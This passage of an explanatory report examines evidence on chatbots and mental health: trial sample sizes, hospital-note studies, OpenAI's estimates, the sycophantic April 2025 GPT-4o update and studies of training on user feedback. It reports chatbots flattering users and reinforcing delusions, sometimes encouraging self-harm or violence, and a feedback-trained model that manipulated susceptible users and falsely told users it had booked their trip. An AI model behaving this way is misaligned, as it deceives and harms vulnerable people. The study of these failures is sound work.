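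A single version of a chatbot behaves more uniformly than a group of therapists can, even when they all follow a manual, but an update changes it for every user at once. Developers can put a therapy manual into a chatbot's instructions, though how closely the chatbot follows it depends on the underlying model. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used simulated patients and clinical experts to check how well a GPT-4o chatbot delivered one structured treatment. Replacing GPT-4o would mean repeating that check.

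Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model is a replaceable part rather than the thing under study. This is a good idea for a tightly structured treatment, in which most of what the chatbot does comes from the manual. It would work less well for an open-ended companion, where the model determines nearly everything the chatbot says.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a bad outcome happens to a share p₁ of the control group and p₂ of the treated group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

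n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%.)

| Rate in control group | Rate in treated group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | About 100 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 31,200 |
| 0.07% | 0.14% | 33,600 |
| 0.07% | 0.077% | 2,350,000 |

The Therabot trial had about 100 people in each group. If 5% of people on the waiting list had a bad outcome, the trial would probably have detected a difference only if the rate among Therabot users was more than three times as high. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each dose, enough to detect roughly a doubling.

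The last two rows use a baseline of 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To detect a 10% rise in that rate, a trial would need about 2.35 million people per group, of whom some 1,645 would be expected to show such signs in one group and 1,810 in the other. No university could recruit that many volunteers, but the two groups together would make up only about 0.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

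A company could assemble them by staging a release. It would keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version while others moved to the new one. It would then count the same signs in both groups over the same week, so that a worrying news story or a change of season would affect both alike. If everyone else got the update, the held-back group could be about half as large, roughly 1.1 million, because the updated group would be so big that it would add almost no uncertainty. This is easier to justify than most experiments because the held-back users keep the chatbot they already had.

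The comparison shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so if both encourage delusions equally often, the difference will be zero. A company that compared each version only with the one before it could also miss a slow decline, because each change might be too small to detect. Keeping one group of users on an old version through several updates would help detect such a decline.

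### A sign in a chat log is not a diagnosis

Even a clear difference between groups of millions of users would be a difference in what they typed, and software that looks for signs of illness in text makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.02% of users are psychotic or manic in a given week and the software flags all of them, but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the rest, such as a novelist or someone asking about a sick brother. It would flag 0.07% of users in total, and five out of every seven flags would be false. If an update caused 10% more real cases, the flagged share would rise only from 0.07% to 0.072%, and detecting that rise would take about 28 million people per group.

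An update can also change what people reveal without changing how ill they are. A version that asks gently about sleep and strange experiences will draw out more signs of illness than one that changes the subject, so it may look more harmful even when it is more helpful. A harmful version can also look safer than it is, because people who become ill enough to go into hospital may stop typing and drop out of the weekly count.

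To learn whether people were getting ill, the company would have to ask them or, with their consent, check their medical records. This is quite practical for common problems. If 5% of users would normally become much more depressed over six months, questionnaires from 31,200 people in each group could detect a rise to 5.5%, provided that the people who didn't reply were similar in both groups. Psychosis is much rarer. Using the earlier round figure of 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, detecting a 10% rise would require medical records for about 6.6 million people in each group, and the company would have to keep the old version running for the whole year.

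## Records of routine use: therapy audits, hospital notes and chat logs

Most trials of therapies and chatbots have followed hundreds or a few thousand people, often for only a few weeks. Health services treat far more people and keep notes on them for years, so their records can include harms too rare or too slow for a trial to detect. But these patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, and the records include a harm only if somebody asks about it or writes it down.

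### What clients said when somebody asked

In a survey published in 2016, Mike Crawford and colleagues asked people treated by 184 services in England and Wales whether the therapy had had lasting bad effects. Of the 14,587 who replied, 763 (about 1 in 20) said it had. People over 65 reported such effects less often than others, and people from ethnic or sexual minorities reported them more often.

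Clients who said they had received too little information before therapy were more likely to report harm. Blease, Lilienfeld and Kelley (2016), in *Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments*, suggest that good information may make clients less anxious and more trusting. They add that therapists who explain little may be less competent in general. Clients who had a bad experience may also remember the information they were given less favorably.

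The 1 in 20 figure depends heavily on who replied. The true share would be about 2.6% if clients with lasting bad effects were twice as likely as others to reply, and about 9.5% if they were half as likely.

The clients also had to judge whether therapy had harmed them, and they could be mistaken, just as satisfied clients can be mistaken about whether it helped. So the survey shows that a sizeable minority of clients believe therapy hurt them. Most services had no routine way of finding this out.

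### Warning the therapist

Some services now track clients' progress at every session. In the best-known system, developed by the psychologist Michael Lambert and his colleagues, clients fill in a 45-question form before each appointment. Software compares the client's score with the usual progress of earlier clients who started at the same level, and alerts the therapist if the client is well behind.

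In 2011 Lambert and Kenichi Shimokawa pooled trials of such systems, including one Lambert had invented, and concluded that they could halve the number of clients who deteriorate. Later results were less impressive. A 2016 Cochrane review found no clear benefit for clients as a whole. In a trial of more than 2,000 patients in English services, published by Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues in 2018, patients who fell behind ended treatment with somewhat milder symptoms if their therapist had received alerts.

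These results are compatible because alerts can help only the clients who trigger them. If a fifth of clients fall behind and the alerts improve their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average over all clients improves by only 0.04. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

A more basic limitation of tracking is that the software compares clients with other people in treatment, not with people who went without it. If a therapy slows everyone's recovery, software that learned from its clients will treat slow recovery as normal and won't flag it. The software can find clients who do worse than others in the same treatment. To detect a treatment that is bad for everyone, it would also need records from clients who had a different one.

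Chatbots could benefit from something similar, because some harm is visible only across many conversations. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. A patient with severe worries about her health describes an ache to ChatGPT, which tells her that it sounds normal and lists the symptoms that would justify calling a doctor. She asks the same thing 20 times a day. Each answer is fine, but together they may worsen her anxiety, and no person is there to notice. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help this patient.

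### Hospital notes from Nashville and Denmark

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville thought they were seeing more patients with delusions involving AI, so they searched the hospital's notes for words related to AI. The search, reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The team then read the matching notes for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

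The final group had 73 patients. Seventeen had used chatbots innocuously, such as to look up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The raters judged that using a chatbot had made psychosis worse in the remaining 28, who were 0.013% of everyone in care.

Seventeen of those last 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 innocuous users and eight of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. But the raters thought a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 cases they thought it had worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and in six that it had become the focus of the delusion. The most likely explanation is that many first-episode patients were already developing symptoms when they turned to the chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in *AI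 Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

The 61% may partly reflect how staff take notes. They ask patients who arrive with a first episode of psychosis what they have been doing for the past few months, but are less likely to ask patients they have treated for schizophrenia for years. The judgement that a chatbot made someone worse is also only an opinion, which the raters formed from another clinician's notes using unvalidated categories.

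A Danish team led by Søren Østergaard, who also co-wrote the report on the student with mania, did a similar search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records up to June 2025. The words "chatbot" or "ChatGPT", or common misspellings of them, appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of these, two assessors agreed that chatbot use might have been harmful. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Some patients with eating disorders had apparently used chatbots to help restrict calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely.

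The Danish rate, 38 in 54,000 or 0.07%, covers every kind of psychiatric problem and is five times Vanderbilt's. Counting only the 11 patients with delusions gives 0.02%, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. The Danish team stressed that the notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Why so few cases reach the notes

Both searches probably missed most of the relevant patients. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, though some of these surveys included only people who already used chatbots. If just 10% of the Danish patients had used one for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, but the notes mention chatbots for only 126 of them, or 2.3%, and staff did not routinely ask. Patients who admit to using a chatbot may still not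 disclose what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models.

The small number of recorded cases also explains why psychiatrists disagree about whether there is a problem. John Torous, who works at a Boston hospital, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. If 100 clinicians shared the 28 Vanderbilt cases, which occurred over 40 months, each would see one about every 12 years, and most would conclude from experience that the problem hardly exists.

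But a low rate can still add up to many people. If 50 million people were in mental health care and 0.013% had a documented case like Vanderbilt's, that would be 6,500 people. If the notes captured only one case in ten, the total would be 65,000, not counting anyone who never saw a clinician. (The 50 million and the one in ten are round numbers for illustration.) The number harmed could also be lower than the number recorded, since some of the 28 would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

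### Before and after GPT-4o

Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. They add that their design can't show that the model was responsible.

About 57% of the study period came after that release, so at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after it. Instead, 24 did, which is too many for chance to be a good explanation. Cases were about four and a half times as frequent after the release as before.

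Growth in use could account for all of that. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to OpenAI, and more than 800 million by October 2025. If chatbots harmed a constant share of their users, cases would have risen steeply whichever model people were using. Doctors also became more likely to ask about chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish notes to greater awareness among staff, though he thinks the cases found so far are only "the tip of the iceberg".

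The release date is also a poor guide to what the patients were using. ChatGPT appears in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default by the last eight months of the study. The four earlier cases can't have involved GPT-4o.

A sudden change that OpenAI soon reversed would make a better test, because the number of users barely changes in a week. If the excessively flattering update of April 2025 made people ill, cases should have risen soon after it was released and fallen once it was withdrawn. No single hospital would have enough cases to show this. Vanderbilt recorded about one case a month after May 2024, so even a doubling for a month would have added only about one patient. Researchers would have to pool records from many hospitals and allow for the weeks or months between a conversation and an admission.

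### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can count signs of illness among far more people than any hospital sees. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of problem. The last column converts these estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
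|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The two suicide percentages also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes hints of suicidal thoughts.

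To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. The company acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method could alter the results considerably. It did not give the system's error rates.

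The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share about mental health depended almost entirely on the definition. It was 0.21% when the researchers counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem.

OpenAI's numbers do not measure harm. The 560,000 could include a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions hearing voices while ChatGPT helps him with a job application. If 0.3% of people (a round number) have psychotic or manic symptoms in an ordinary week, 2.4 million of 800 million users, more than four times OpenAI's estimate, would have them even if ChatGPT had no effect. The estimate is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill, but it shows how many vulnerable people a bad model update could reach.

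Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures measure such different things that even an exact match would have been a coincidence. The 0.013% is the share of patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen at some point in 40 months. The 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that broke the company's guidelines in ordinary use by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and about 80% for emotional reliance. It didn't give the original rates, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Across hundreds of thousands of troubled users, the higher rate would mean many more replies that broke the guidelines.

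OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported an audience of more than one billion people a week by September 2026, but the company doesn't seem to have published newer percentages. At the old rate, 700,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate has risen or fallen over more than a year of model updates.

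### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers have begun to get limited access to information about real conversations. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and used it to make its simulated patients more realistic. In August 2026 it published a dataset describing the real conversations and a template of the legal agreements it had signed. In its simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. The lower rates are encouraging, but the simulations do not measure how many real users got such replies.

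Anthropic ran a pilot that let outsiders use real conversations to answer their own research questions. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, three research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each got answers based on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's system analysed the conversations and released only totals, so the researchers never saw the conversations themselves. This protects users, but the researchers had to trust the system's labels.

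That trust needs checking. Another team used a language model to label messages, and the researchers then read some of them. The model flagged 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts towards others, but the researchers agreed about only 82, so the unchecked count would have been 62% too high. For suicidal thoughts, they agreed about 69 of 81.

### Nineteen people's conversations

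Those messages came from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of what chatbots said to people who became deluded. It collected the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, 81% of them with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide.

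The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 labels for things that users or chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was conscious, and had a Gemini model apply the labels to every message. About half the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of theirs.

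The headline figure for sycophancy is less informative. The paper puts it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, and both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which good therapists do routinely. A more worrying figure is the 37.5% of messages in which chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. One chatbot told a user that a point he had just made was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

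When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. They discouraged violence after only 17% of violent messages. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% in one place and 17% in another. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

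Conversations also continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but someone falling in love with a chatbot will probably talk to it for longer anyway.

Like the Human Line reports, these logs leave out users who came to no harm. If chatbots flatter those users just as much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. To check this, researchers would need the logs of similar heavy users who stayed well. Sharma and colleagues' 1.5 million Claude conversations include ordinary users but hardly any information about what happened to them afterwards.

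### Putting the conversations and the patients together

Hospitals know who became ill, but they rarely know what a chatbot told those patients. AI companies have the conversations, but without diagnoses they can't tell which users became ill. Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco is trying to combine the two sources by inviting psychiatric patients to share their chatbot logs, which it will compare with what their clinicians know about their mental health.

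Dated logs and medical records could help show whether heavy chatbot use contributes to an episode or is only an early sign of one, like the many showers that one of Sarma's patients takes when manic. Researchers could see whether a patient's sleep and beliefs had changed before the long conversations began, and who introduced a delusional idea and who kept it going. A companion paper to the study of the 19 logs, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, concludes that users can be powerful in starting a delusion, but that the chatbot "acts as a flywheel" that sustains the delusion.

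Patients with the most embarrassing conversations may refuse to share them, and the team would still need people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well for comparison. But dated logs could at least link a harmful reply to a particular model update if they record which model wrote it. In the delusion study, researchers couldn't identify the model for nine of the 19 people.

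## Ratings and A/B tests inside the companies: what selects a chatbot's behaviour

Even if researchers could link a harmful reply to a particular model update, they would still need to know why the company released that update. OpenAI's decision to release an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is fairly well documented. The company published two explanations after withdrawing the update, and journalists later interviewed some of the people involved.

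### The April 2025 update

After releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI kept updating it under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and combined the ones that seemed to help. The training combined several reward signals, such as a reply's correctness, its safety and whether users liked it.

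The April update combined a new signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked good alone, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither explanation gives results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the flattery that signal caused.

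OpenAI had relied on users' choices before. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly any better at science or reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the choices in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

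Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users, and sessions in which experienced staff chatted with the model. It also ran A/B tests, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and measuring the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four said one candidate for the April update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

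An A/B test is a randomised trial, the most reliable design in the history of therapy research, so there is little reason to doubt that people liked HH more. The problem was that OpenAI used it to measure satisfaction, which is among the weakest evidence that a treatment is safe.

The people who talked to HH before its release were less impressed. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times, however, that the tone team had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called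 that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users noticed immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

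The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. So the company removed the most conspicuous flattery within five days, but a milder form remained. GPT-4o was the default model until August, so flattery remains a possible explanation for the cluster of delusions that began between April and September 2025.

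### The arithmetic of selection

OpenAI chose HH from several versions by comparing how users responded to them, which is a form of selection. The geneticist George Price found a simple equation for this. In a form that leaves out any change between a thing and its copies, it is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success

The covariance is the average of trait × success minus the average trait × the average success. It is positive when versions with more of the trait tend to be more successful. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the equation describes any collection in which some members contribute more than others to the next round, whether or not they are living things.

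Suppose a company has four equally common versions of a chatbot. "Flattery" is the share of conversations in which a version flatters the user, and "success" is how often people come back to that version, relative to version A. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Flattery | Success | Flattery × success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.408 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.04 | 0.624 |
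| D | 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.520 |

The covariance is 0.520 − 0.5 × 1.03 = 0.005, and dividing it by 1.03 gives about 0.005. If each version's share of users grew in proportion to its success, average flattery would rise from 0.5 to 0.505 in the first round and to about 0.69 after 50 rounds. Therapies probably spread more like this, as therapists gradually take up methods that seem to work for their colleagues.

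If a company ships only the winner, everyone gets version D, and average flattery jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 at once. This happens however small D's lead is, as long as the company's test can detect it. If all the gaps in success were a tenth as large, gradual selection would be about ten times slower, but the company would still ship D.

Small leads of this kind are easy to detect. By the sample-size formula used for trials, a company needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect that 51% of users come back the next day instead of 50%. It would need about 60 times as many to detect a 10% rise in the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test large enough to show that a version is more popular can therefore be far too small to show that it is more dangerous.

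The same process can spread good behaviour just as fast. If people return because a chatbot gives correct answers, selection will favour the most accurate version. Gardner stresses that Price's equation defines selection and doesn't predict what selection will favour. To find out whether it favours flattery, someone has to measure the covariance.

### When ratings reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, did this for the training step, in which the things that compete are possible replies to the same message. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be the reply's reward, and β how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. For an idealised version of the usual training method, they proved that

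change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

This is Price's equation with e^(βr) as the measure of success. It also shows that ratings can do no damage if a model already corrects the user every time, because A then never varies, the covariance is zero, and training has no flattery to amplify.

To test whether replies that agree with a user's error tend to score higher in practice, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which developers train to imitate people's ratings. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers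 generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

So training on ratings doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these questions it favoured the truth. But these questions had known answers. A rater who reads one side of a quarrel between two sisters can't look up who was right, so a reply that agrees with that side may well be rated more highly.

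Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that people favour agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a riskier signal than ratings from paid raters who judge strangers' conversations.

### Models trained on thumbs and hearts

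Researchers already had experimental evidence before the April update that training on user feedback could go badly wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs up if it supported them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

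The researchers then made the ratings more realistic by having only 2% of users reward bad advice. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the other 98% good advice. The result didn't depend on describing them as gullible.

A/B tests and audits that rely on averages can miss a harm confined to 2% of users because it barely changes the average. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

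Neither remedy was reliable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not always. In a travel-booking task where the booking software failed, the model trained without this filter learned to tell users that it had booked their trip, while the model trained with it learned to talk them out of travelling.

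These simulated users had instructions to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, provides better evidence on that. The researchers trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart emoji, then used its predictions as one of the rewards for training a new chatbot. They compared two versions trained this way with an ordinary one in an A/B test, with at least a million messages for each.

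| Weight given to hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained on heart reactions became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the models learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had typed gibberish.

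Han and colleagues reported no manipulation like that in the simulations, although they looked mostly at averages and hand-picked examples. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery seems most likely to matter. The predictor tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was right, and its scores didn't reliably distinguish true statements from false ones. The researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

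Hearts are also a very narrow basis for choosing a chatbot's manner, since users give them to only about one reply in 1,000. The winning version earned 280 more hearts per million replies. Users' opinions of the 998,720 replies without a heart did not affect the result.

The researchers nevertheless proposed using the predictor to decide which models to release. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions, so Meta could block any model predicted to get fewer hearts. They added that Meta should do this only alongside checks on safety and accuracy.

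Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They warn that slower signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies. That difficulty is one reason short-term feedback is tempting.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people come to regret a chatbot's advice, but not when the chatbot has changed what they believe. They may hold the new belief for years, as most people who recovered memories of abuse in therapy did.

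### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which praised users less and pushed back more against delusions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. Many users were upset. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

Altman gave in almost immediately. On 8 August he announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. VentureBeat reported that he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

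Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on the social network X from the week GPT-4o went offline. According to The Free Press Journal, more than a third described it as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. Complaints like these don't show that GPT-4o had harmed the people who made them, since some had used it for creative writing and preferred its style. Warmth also differs from flattery, and the British trial of warm and cold chatbots found no average effect of warmth on mental health. But a user whose delusion GPT-4o had encouraged would have had the same reason to want it back, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the number of complaints which kind of user was complaining.

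On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage was probably higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

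The protesters, organised under the hashtag #keep4o, considered 15 days' warning a broken promise. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI also withdrew the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from outside developers, who could still use other versions.

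OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had "directly shaped" its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth. GPT-5.1 was also gone from ChatGPT by 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-4o's retirement date therefore doesn't show when its flattery declined.

### Release tests, advisers and written rules

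After April 2025, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. Until then, its research on emotional reliance had played no part in release decisions. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many users showed signs of distress, OpenAI promised to test every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. It also set up a council of outside experts on mental health and on how people interact with computers.

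These changes matter because HH faced no formal test that could count flattery against it. But a test that blocks only the worst versions leaves the pressure towards flattery in place. Suppose the company with the four invented versions refuses to release anything with flattery above 0.5. Versions C and D fail, and the company ships B, the more flattering of the two that pass. If engineers then produce a version at 0.49 that users like slightly better, it will replace B.

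The alternative is to subtract a penalty for flattery from each version's score. In the example, success rises by 0.1 for each extra unit of flattery, so D still wins if the penalty is only 0.05 per unit. With a penalty of 0.15 per unit, A, the least flattering version, wins with 0.97 to D's 0.94. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty.

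Either approach needs a reliable way to detect flattery. A chatbot can support a false belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and software may not detect this as agreement. Companies could then end up selecting for flattery that their software misses, much as the booking model replaced an obvious lie with subtle discouragement.

Written rules are weak without such tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH. Publishing the rule still helped, because it gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to and made it hard for the company to defend the update as a matter of taste.

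Companies can also put product goals ahead of their safety researchers' advice. After the month-long trial with MIT found that the heaviest users were the loneliest, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that nothing happened for months. The criticism was partly fair, but a reminder to take a break has little downside, and OpenAI demanded much less evidence of safety before it released HH.

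### What customers and critics reward

Concern for its reputation can change a company's behaviour faster than a clinical study can. Public ridicule helped to end the April update in a few days, but it works best against behaviour that looks absurd in a screenshot. GG flattered people less blatantly, and it stayed in use. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely man about his neighbours won't be ridiculed on social media, because only he sees the conversation.

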